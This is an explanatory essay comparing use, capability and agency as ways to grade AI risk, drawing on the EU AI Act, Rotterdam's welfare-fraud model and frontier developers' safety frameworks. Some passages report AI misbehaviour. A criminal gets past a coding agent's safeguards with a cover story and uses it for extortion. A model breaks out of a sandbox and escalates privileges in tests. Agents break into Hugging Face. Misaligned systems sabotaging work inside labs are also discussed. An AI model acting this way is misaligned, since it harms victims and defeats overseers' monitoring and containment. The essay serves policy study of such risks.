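# Use, capability or agency as the main variable for grading AI risk

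## What it means to grade AI risk by one variable

Grading AI risk means sorting AI systems into classes by how dangerous they are, so that the more dangerous ones face more testing, more safeguards or a ban. Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers all do this, but they disagree about which property, or grading variable, should decide the class. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems mainly by use, meaning what a system is for and whom it affects. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, sort mainly by capability, meaning what a model can do when someone gets it to perform at its best. A smaller body of research uses agency, the degree to which a system pursues goals by choosing its own actions.

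Between 2017 and 2021 the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help pick which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model file, the code and the training data. It reports that the model used 500 stacked decision trees, each with up to nine questions, to turn 315 pieces of information about a person into a score between 0 and 1. The inputs included age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients a year, sometimes with home visits, and some lost part or all of their benefits over small errors. In its own evaluation, the city found the model only 50 percent better at predicting fraud than a random draw. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, says that the score only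 selected people for an interview and that a human consultant judged every case.

A software company has built a coding agent with internet access by connecting a language model to tools. The agent can write and run programs, search the web and change files until it has finished a job. On most days it fixes bugs and harms nobody.

Whether the fraud score or the agent deserves more scrutiny depends on the variable used to grade them. The fraud score ranks higher on use because it affects the income of people who have little else to live on. The agent ranks higher on capability, since the score's decision trees can do only one thing, and on agency, since the agent takes hundreds of steps on its own and the score takes none. Choosing between these answers requires an account of risk that does not already assume any of the three variables.

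### Risk and its four factors

There is little dispute about how to define risk. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the same definition for the most advanced models. Supporters of grading by use and of grading by capability therefore want to grade the same thing, but they disagree about which variable best stands in for it.

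Probability and severity can be combined in different ways, however. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, start from expected risk, which multiplies the probability P of each possible event E by its severity s and adds up the results: Σ P(E) × s(E). An extreme harm with a tiny probability can add little to this total, and a regulator who relied on the total alone would then put the system in the lowest class. An alternative, which they call severity-first, starts with how bad the harm would be and considers probability only for systems above a certain severity. They read the AI Act this way because some of its bans, such as the one on live facial recognition by police in public places, apply (with exceptions) however unlikely the harm is in a given case.

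The probability of harm also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose one chatbot conversation in a million does serious harm. The risk per conversation looks negligible, but if people hold ten million independent conversations a year, the expected number of harms is ten, and the chance of at least one, 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷), exceeds 99.99 percent. Older industries fix the unit in advance. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours and a British nuclear limit on deaths per plant-year. AI has no such convention, and Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies may pick whichever unit makes their risk look lowest, a practice they call risk hacking. A firm that collects little data will observe few harms and can then report a probability of zero.

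Machine-safety engineers have long split probability into more manageable parts. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), an identical adoption of an international technical report, tells assessors to look at people's exposure to a hazard, the probability of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. With severity added, and with AI in place of presses and saws, this gives a simple formula:

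**expected harm = exposure × chance of failure × severity × chance that nobody corrects it in time**

Exposure is the number of people or events that a system affects in a fixed period. Failure includes ordinary errors, actions that nobody wanted, and successful misuse by an attacker. Severity is the harm from one failure that isn't caught. The last factor is the chance that no person or safeguard catches a failure before it does damage. If a system can fail in several ways, the total is found by multiplying the factors for each way and adding the results.

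The formula fits slow harms badly unless one chooses the unit carefully. The same machinery standard notes that a worker can injure his back by lifting one load that is too heavy or by lifting light loads for years, when the total dose matters. Gasiola and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists personalised product suggestions among the applications that present no particular risk. That is surely right for a single suggestion, but it does not show how a year of them affects a person.

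Models of AI misuse already combine several variables in much the same way. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the yearly number of attack attempts by the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that attackers would do without AI. They scale the AI-enabled harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public programming interface and lower for restricted access. It can be higher if the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. They acknowledge that their parameter values are illustrative, but under this structure two releases of the same AI model, with identical capabilities, can carry very different risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*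 (2025) uses similar components. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a shorter version with three probabilities, which are the chance that a capability exists, the chance that it is misused, and the chance that misuse leads to harm.

Each of the three grading variables affects more than one factor. Use mostly affects exposure and severity, because it determines whom a system affects and what they could lose. It also has some effect on correction, because only some settings offer an appeal. Capability limits how severe a harm can get, and more of it can raise or lower the chance of failure. A more accurate fraud model would flag fewer innocent people, while a model that is better at hacking makes an attacker more likely to succeed. Agency most directly affects correction, because a system that acts without asking bypasses the person who might have stopped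 it. It can also raise exposure by increasing the number of actions per hour. Human review does not guarantee correction, though. Rotterdam's consultants could clear a person whom the score had wrongly picked out, but only after the investigation had taken place.

### Models and systems

The schemes also grade different objects. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of AI models. For neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The distinction fits Rotterdam well enough. The 500 trees were the model, and the system was the trees plus the software that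 fed them city records and produced a ranking. The home visits are part of a third object, the deployment context, which covers where a system operates, by whom, on whom and for what.

Courts have had to distinguish a model from the system built around it. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model, reasoning that components of the application had elicited the material. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, tried to use the same distinction as a defence, arguing that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the database of faces that regulators objected to.

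Under this distinction, the coding agent gets two grades, one for its model and one for the whole system. The European Commission explains that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system, because it usually has an interface. The EU AI Act applies its use-based tiers to systems and a separate set of rules to general-purpose models. Company frameworks mostly set thresholds for models, although OpenAI's highest cyber threshold refers in part to a model together with its tools. Agency scales have to grade the system, since a model without tools can choose few actions. Some schemes therefore only appear to conflict, because a harmless model can be part of a dangerous system, as *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues for models that feed into larger decision pipelines.

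### Three meanings of "primary"

Calling use, capability or agency the primary variable can mean three things. It can mean that the variable predicts harm better than any other single property, that it determines which duties apply, or that it organises research and helps people know what to look for. A variable can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

Koessler and colleagues show that a more accurate measure of risk is not always a more practical trigger for safeguards. In theory, they argue, developers should decide when to add safeguards by estimating risk directly, but these estimates are still too unreliable to base the decision on. They recommend capability as the main trigger because it is easier to measure, though it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Training compute is a much worse proxy, but developers know it early, so it is useful as a first filter.

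Use has similar strengths and weaknesses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that whether an agent is high-risk under the Act "depends on its application domain, not its architecture", so a provider can determine this without running tests. Yet Koessler and colleagues point out that likelihood and severity do not define the boundaries between the Act's categories, so the fact that the categories are easy to apply is no evidence that they predict harm well. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. Under that reading, the coding agent's provider could lower its risk class by rewriting its instructions and contracts, but the risk would fall only as far as customers obeyed them.

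Agency has mostly served as a concept for thinking about risk, though some proposals would base requirements on it. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for firms that build agents for internal use, calculates an agency level for each agent and shows it to the user, but doesn't use it to calculate the final risk tier. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) would use standard agency levels to trigger compulsory testing before release. Evidence that agency is a helpful concept supports the TrustX approach but not yet the compulsory tests, which need levels that outsiders can measure and that track harm.

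### Missed harms and false alarms

Grading AI risk by one variable can produce missed harms, where a system that does severe harm gets a low grade, and false alarms, where a system that does little harm gets a high grade. Any scheme can avoid one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, grading every system as dangerous would eliminate missed harms but increase false alarms. A fair comparison of schemes therefore has to count both.

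A severe harm from a system graded low is stronger evidence against a grading scheme than a lack of harm from a system graded high, provided that the scheme was applied correctly and the harm was not a freak accident. A system with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a disaster each year will most likely get through ten years without one, even though its high grade is correct. The high grade may also have led to the safeguards that prevented harm. The evidence that a high grade was a false alarm becomes convincing when many similar systems have run for a long time, under ordinary precautions, with little harm.

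Counterexamples rarely defeat a position, because its defenders can reinterpret them. Some replies legitimately keep the same variable, such as proposing a better test of capability, but others bring in a second variable under the name of the first. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, defines capabilities as the actions that a system can autonomously execute with its tools, such as running code or searching the internet. By that definition, the coding agent scores high on "capability" partly because it is autonomous, so the framework's success would support grading by agency as much as grading by capability. The proposal to regulate agency openly combines agency with use, since it would let the permitted level of agency vary by domain, with the AI Act's risk categories as a guide.

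One way to test which variable a risk grade depends on is to hold the stated variable fixed and change something else. Suppose Rotterdam had used the same 500 trees to decide who should receive a leaflet about debt advice. Capability and agency would be unchanged, but almost all of the harm would be gone. Someone who claims to grade by capability, but calls the fraud score dangerous because people could lose their benefits, is therefore grading by use. The same test can be applied to the coding agent. Suppose it kept its model and its purpose of repairing bugs, but a programmer had to approve every command. If that change removed most of the danger, neither the model's capability nor the agent's stated use could explain the difference.

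## Grading by use in the EU AI Act

The best argument for grading by use is that a system can become more dangerous while its software stays the same. At an automated border gate, for example, a system compares a traveller's face with the picture on her passport chip. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not class this check as high-risk, because it only confirms that she is who she claims to be. If the gate also compares her face with a criminal database, it performs remote biometric identification, which is a high-risk use. If police run the matching live on cameras in a public square, the Act bans it, except in cases such as searches for missing persons.

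The extra danger comes partly from the consequences of an error. A failed passport check might mean a few minutes at a staffed desk, while a wrong match with a wanted person can lead to arrest. The setting also changes the chance of an error. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. The passport check makes one comparison, but a search through 100,000 faces makes 100,000. If errors are independent, the chance that an innocent traveller is matched with someone in the database is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(100,000), or about 9.5 percent. A test of the error rate per comparison would give the same result for both uses. The Commission also points out that people who feel watched may stop exercising their freedom of assembly, even if the software makes no errors.

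Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the general argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is the phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The malicious part is the linked page, which the language model has no access to when it writes the text. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where the missing context is available.

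The European Commission's reasoning is about people who cannot easily defend themselves. Its overview page, *AI Act*, explains that it may be impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, so a rejected applicant for a job or a benefit may struggle to show unfair treatment. The draft guidelines add that recruitment is the main way into the labour market and that employers know far more than applicants do. A chess program can be as opaque as a hiring program without affecting anyone's livelihood.

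These arguments support grading a system by the context in which it is actually used. The Act mostly grades by intended purpose, the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The stated purpose usually matches the actual use, and it has the advantage that authorities can read it before anyone is harmed. Most of the difficulties with the Act's scheme arise when the two differ.

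### One hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a company plans to sell recruiters a tool that reads CVs, compares them with the job description and records of earlier hires, and gives each applicant a score out of 100. The recruiter sees the top five and can overrule the ranking. The company has to work out the tool's risk grade before putting it on the market.

The Act first defines an AI system, in Article 3(1), as a machine-based system that operates with some level of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A hiring tool that has learned from earlier hires which features to reward meets this definition. It is harder to say whether simpler programs, such as those used in some welfare offices, meet it.

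Article 5 bans certain practices outright. The European Commission counts nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The scoring tool does none of these. But if the company added video interviews and inferred from applicants' faces whether they were nervous, it would fall under the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, which the Commission reads broadly enough to include recruitment. Inferring mood from the wording of a cover letter would fall outside the ban, because typed text is not biometric data, although the rhythm of someone's typing is. Even in the banned tier, the grade therefore depends on technique as well as use.

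Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk class. The first is for products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system qualifies if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. This route excludes a system that scores CVs, because it is neither such a product nor a safety component of one.

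The other route is Annex III, which names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Each of these areas has a closed list of uses, and a system counts as high-risk under an area only if its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the scoring tool falls under it.

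The company can still seek an exemption under Article 6(3), which exempts an Annex III system that meets any one of four conditions. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. The European Commission interprets all four narrowly. It excludes scoring and ranking from "narrow procedural" tasks, and it does not accept an evaluation of a particular case as mere preparation. The scoring tool therefore does not qualify. Even if it met one of the conditions, it would not be exempt, because Article 6(3) never exempts a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as reliability, health or likely performance at work.

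So the tool is high-risk. That does not make it illegal, but its provider will have to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. If the tool also chats with applicants, Article 50 separately requires that they be told they are dealing with an AI system. Lawyers often call systems subject only to these transparency duties "limited risk". The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places most AI in the remaining class, minimal risk, where the Act imposes hardly any duties.

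Small changes to what the company sells would move the tool up or down this scale, as the Commission's examples for employment show.

| Version of the tool | Grade | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Infers applicants' emotions from video | Prohibited | Biometric emotion recognition at work |
| Scores and ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | Evaluates candidates |
| Matches jobseekers with vacancies for an employment agency | High-risk | Affects whom the agency refers to employers |
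| Files CVs in a searchable database | Exempt under Article 6(3) | Organises information without judging it |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt under Article 6(3) | Handles logistics only |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who runs it herself | Outside Annex III | Employers have no control over it |

The agency's matching tool and the jobseeker's tool could contain the same model and compare the same CV with the same vacancies. The Commission distinguishes them because the jobseeker starts and manages her own search. This distinction makes sense as a response to the power of employers and agencies, but it is less convincing as a measure of harm. If the jobseeker's tool kept steering women towards badly paid posts, those women would lose much the same opportunities as they would through a biased agency, and they might never notice.

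A small difference in what a program does can also change its classification. A program that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description is exempt, but the Commission would classify it as high-risk if it chose the qualifications itself, since those choices help determine who can apply successfully.

### Human involvement and material influence

The recruiter's power to overrule the ranking does not lower the tool's grade. In the draft, the European Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III, and a human reviewer does not change a tool's purpose. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if promising that oversight were enough to escape high-risk status.

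A person's role can matter indirectly, through the exemption in Article 6(3). The exemption rests on the idea that a system poses no significant risk if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission takes this to mean that the system does not affect the substance of the decision, whoever makes it. One of its examples is a background-check tool that labels applicants low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but when there are many applicants the employer may drop those labelled high risk before anyone reads their files, so the tool shapes the outcome despite the review.

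Autonomy has a different role when the Commission decides which uses belong in Annex III. Article 7(2) tells it to consider, among other things:

- how far a system acts autonomously and whether a person can override it
- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect
- whether those people depend on the outcome or have less power than the deployer
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the result
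- what harm the use has already caused, and what benefits it brings

These criteria are close to a full account of risk, since they include severity, exposure and correction. But once a use is on the list, the provider of a particular system does not assess it against them again. The Commission says explicitly that Article 6(3) involves no separate risk assessment beyond its four conditions. The Act therefore grades systems almost entirely by use, although it considers many variables when choosing which uses to list.

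If human review lowered the grade, any provider could add a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends, and authorities would have to examine each workplace to find out. Purpose is much easier to check. However, a ranking that experienced recruiters question every day gets the same grade as one that rejects people automatically, even though the second leaves far less chance of correction. Nor can a company get a lower grade by proving that its scorer is accurate and fair. Some systems will therefore get a higher grade than their risk warrants, but providers can still use such evidence to show that they have met their duties.

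### General-purpose systems and linked agents

Annex III was written with specific products in mind, but a chatbot or an office assistant can serve hundreds of purposes. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models grade them by capability, and one of the tests is a compute threshold in Article 51 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). A system built on such a model still needs to be graded by its uses.

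The European Commission demands that providers of such systems rule out high-risk uses in all their materials, including advertising. A company that sells an office assistant cannot rely on terms of service that forbid using it for hiring decisions if its advertisements show a manager sorting CVs with it.

The Commission would apply this rule in particular where high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable given the system's "functionalities and capabilities". Capability therefore affects a grade that is supposed to depend on use, because a provider whose system can do more has more uses to exclude. The rule makes it harder for providers to avoid the high-risk grade by describing a system's purpose vaguely. It could also make an assistant high-risk even when hardly any customer uses it for hiring.

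Linked agents raise the opposite problem, since a provider could divide one high-risk job into several harmless-looking ones. For example, one agent might copy CVs into a database, a second might compare the entries with a job description, and a third might send interview invitations. The copying agent might qualify for an exemption on its own, but the European Commission would grade all three as a single system if their joint output materially influences who gets an interview. Parts that are "genuinely separable" could keep their exemption. However, a strict reader could take another, broader passage in the draft to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system, even one that only books meeting rooms. Under either reading, the Commission considers what the agents accomplish together rather than how independently they act.

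The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines were still a draft on 12 November, when The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) summarised them for employers. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

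### Later deadlines and a new ban

The high-risk duties have not started. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The deadline for providers of Annex III systems, including the hiring tool, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in the products covered by Annex I, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published a first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the remaining standards.

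The same article describes a transitional rule under which a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches its CV scorer in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for as long as it leaves the design largely unchanged. The exemption is narrower for systems meant for public authorities, for which the draft guidelines give a compliance deadline of 2 August 2030. There is no practical evidence yet on whether the duties reduce harm, so the argument for the high-risk class rests on how the class is designed.

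The Omnibus also contains the clearest example of lawmakers adding a use to the Act in response to a new harm. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The best-known targets are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) describes the ban as a direct result of a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

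The ban took about nine months to go from the Council's negotiating position to application, which is quick for EU legislation. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament put forward a similar one. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) records that the Council approved the final text on 29 June and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July. But lawmakers were already amending the Act for other reasons, and they might have taken much longer to respond to a harm that came to light when they were not.

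The penalties are the heaviest in the Act. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Banning a use does not by itself remove the tools from app stores, and the article adds that on the first day the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services.

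The ban covers more than a system's stated purpose. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) distinguishes systems that companies sell for creating such images from systems that they sell without reasonable measures to prevent it. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of the necessary safeguards. A general image generator with an innocent purpose can therefore break the rule because of what its users can make it do, so the rule is partly a test of capability. Lawmakers evidently did not want to rely only on the provider's description of its product, and for this harm they were right, since few companies would advertise the worst use of an image generator.

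Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies only to the part of this ban that depends on consent. Child sexual abuse material is illegal in nearly any setting, so a safeguard inside the system needs little context to identify it. But an image generator cannot determine from a photograph whether the woman in it agreed to the generated image, so a developer who wants to be safe may have to block some lawful images too.

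### Outdated lists and convenient purposes

The main objection to the Act's grading by use is that a fixed list of uses goes out of date and that the company with the most to gain from a low grade defines the system's intended purpose.

Article 7 lets the European Commission keep Annex III up to date by adding uses through a delegated act, which is a faster procedure than new legislation. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list every year. A new use has to fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already there. The Commission could add a new way of monitoring employees quite easily, but adding a ninth area would require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

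AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, may test this limit because they fit none of the eight areas well. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed companions and agents in November 2026 as possible topics for its work. If companions caused serious harm, the Commission could use the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, but probably not Article 7. Recommender algorithms are an older omission from Annex III and affect more people.

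The Act has better protection against a provider that misdescribes its product. A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) has to document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) explains that the Omnibus reduced the information the provider must enter but kept registration compulsory. National authorities can re-examine the grade, order corrections and fine a provider that chose a low grade to avoid its duties. But the provider makes the first assessment itself, and an authority has to notice the system before it can correct a wrong grade.

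Article 25 covers cases where a provider describes its product honestly but a customer changes the use. Suppose a recruitment agency licenses a writing assistant whose maker has consistently excluded its use for hiring decisions, and then sets it up to rank applicants. By changing the intended purpose, the agency takes on the duties of a provider. This puts responsibility on the firm that created the risk, which is what a defender of grading by use should want. However, the agency may find the duties hard to fulfil because it did not train the model and may not know what data went into it. It is also unclear how small a change is enough to transfer these duties. A manager who pastes twenty CVs into a chatbot has used it for selection, but she has not built or sold anything. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

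Defenders can also point to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines as use outside the intended purpose that predictable human behaviour may bring about. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse. This adds a safeguard in the case of the CV scorer, whose maker would have to consider, for instance, that busy recruiters might reject everyone below the top five without looking. But the duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk, and foreseeable misuse does not normally put a system in that class. The draft relaxes this for general-purpose systems only where the provider has failed to exclude the use.

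The reply is weakest when people misuse a system on purpose. A fraudster who uses a lawful office assistant to write phishing emails will ignore its terms of service and will not register as a provider under Article 25. The assistant's intended purpose remains accurate, and its grade stays the same, however much damage he does with it.

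## Grading by capability in frontier safety policy

In early 2025 a criminal with little technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker gave the agent a cover story, then let it scan thousands of network entry points, break in, steal data and write ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. A grade based on capability would have reflected what the agent could do for someone who ignored its terms of service, a danger that a grade based on its intended purpose, writing software, would have missed.

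A general-purpose model also has no single use to grade. The same model can mark homework, repair a website or look for weaknesses in a bank's network. Grading it by use means either waiting to see what customers do with it or assuming its worst possible use, and the second option comes close to grading by capability.

Regulators can reasonably wait for evidence from deployment when the harm is reversible. A city that has used a faulty fraud score, for example, can withdraw it and repay the people it wronged. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers, among other dangers, weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. Nobody can withdraw a pathogen once it has spread. Regulators also cannot collect a deployment record of harm on that scale, so the evidence has to come from tests before a model is released.

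A declared purpose is also a poor guide to risk once a model has left its developer's control. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads weights that the developer has published, can remove the safeguards without agreeing to any terms and still have the model's capabilities. Some dangers arise before a model becomes a product. Anthropic expects sabotage by a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, to be most plausible at first inside AI companies, where models help to train and test their successors. Such a model may have no customers or sales materials from which an authority could infer its purpose.

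Risk depends on safeguards as well as capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether criminals can use a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. The frameworks use capability to decide how strong those safeguards need to be.

### From a threat to a safeguard

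The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons shows how such a framework works. The framework begins with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how. Here, a small group with basic technical training, such as undergraduate science degrees, wants to make and use a weapon of a known type. The dangerous capability is the ability to help them at any stage, from obtaining the weapon to deploying it. A model reaches the threshold if its help would be significant and the weapon has serious potential for catastrophic damage, so a model that only explains textbook chemistry stays below it.

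Evaluators then test whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. A model's poor performance means little if testers made little effort to draw out its abilities, so in 2024 Anthropic began requiring them to match the effort it expects from real adversaries. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance, reasoning that predefined tests could miss a new danger or lead to a warning too early. Its staff instead had to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from the threshold.

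Crossing the threshold calls for a set of protections that Anthropic labels ASL-3. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described four layers of defence against misuse:

- access controls suited to the users and the setting
- classifiers, separate models that check prompts and answers as they appear
- slower monitoring that looks at conversations in more detail
- a rapid response to jailbreaks, the tricks that users find for getting around safeguards

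Security controls make the weights harder to steal. Under the policy, the full set of measures should be backed by a strong argument that neither users nor thieves will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Use becomes relevant again at this last stage. Under the 2024 plan, Anthropic would relax its filters for a partner after judging how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial its project was. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse, because the developer gets some of that context by vetting the user. But the developer can't vet everyone, and a vetted user can lie.

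### Three developers' thresholds

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold applies to models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber levels, High and Critical. In version 2, as Jackson and colleagues reproduce it, a model equipped with tools can reach Critical by developing, without human help, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended, vital systems. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its first cyber level at "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".

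The three thresholds are of different kinds. Anthropic's describes the person whom the model helps, and OpenAI's describes what the model can do by itself. Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm, which also depends on the number of attackers and the quality of defences. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had reached Google DeepMind's level. Because a model could reach that level without any change in its capabilities, the threshold grades risk as well as capability.

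A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given "only a high-level desired goal". This criterion partly measures independence, because a model that could find the same flaws but needed an expert to choose each step would not meet it.

Anthropic mixes its variables more openly. Its table has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one row concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A system falls under that row if people rely on it heavily and it has both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". If a company revoked that access, the system could no longer fall under the row, even with its abilities unchanged.

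The frameworks also cover different dangers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed the ability to enhance or automate destructive cyberattacks. The table in version 3.4 covers known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Hacking ability alone could therefore put a model in OpenAI's highest class, but it would not put the model over any of Anthropic's listed thresholds.

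The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI, a research institute, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

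It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for instance if it is clearly ahead in building a model that can automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The argument about competition is serious, but accepting it weakens the link between grade and safeguard that made capability thresholds attractive. A provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act will not be able to drop its duties just because a competitor ignores them.

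### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's lower cyber level, High, covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI first treated a model as High in this field with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In August it warned that a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach Critical. It cited a precedent from biology, where in June 2025, as its models approached High, it had set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing.

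On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes two of the tests. In one, the model linked several flaws in a web browser to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and run commands on the computer outside it. In the other, it combined flaws in a hardened operating system to gain privileges it was not supposed to have.

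OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development and before release, but does not forbid release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers due to follow within days. The standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing a working demonstration of an exploit. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI expected to open a programme called Daybreak Blue to more defenders later.

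OpenAI also paused some training, including work on Astra, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and used the time to strengthen isolation and monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring required about 20 percent more computation and that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

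Astra's grade applies to the model, but the public and the testers use different systems built on it. A subscriber may get less help with hacking from the standard version than from a weaker model with poor filters. The high grade still shows what an attacker would gain by stealing the weights or defeating the filters, but not how much risk remains when the safeguards are working.

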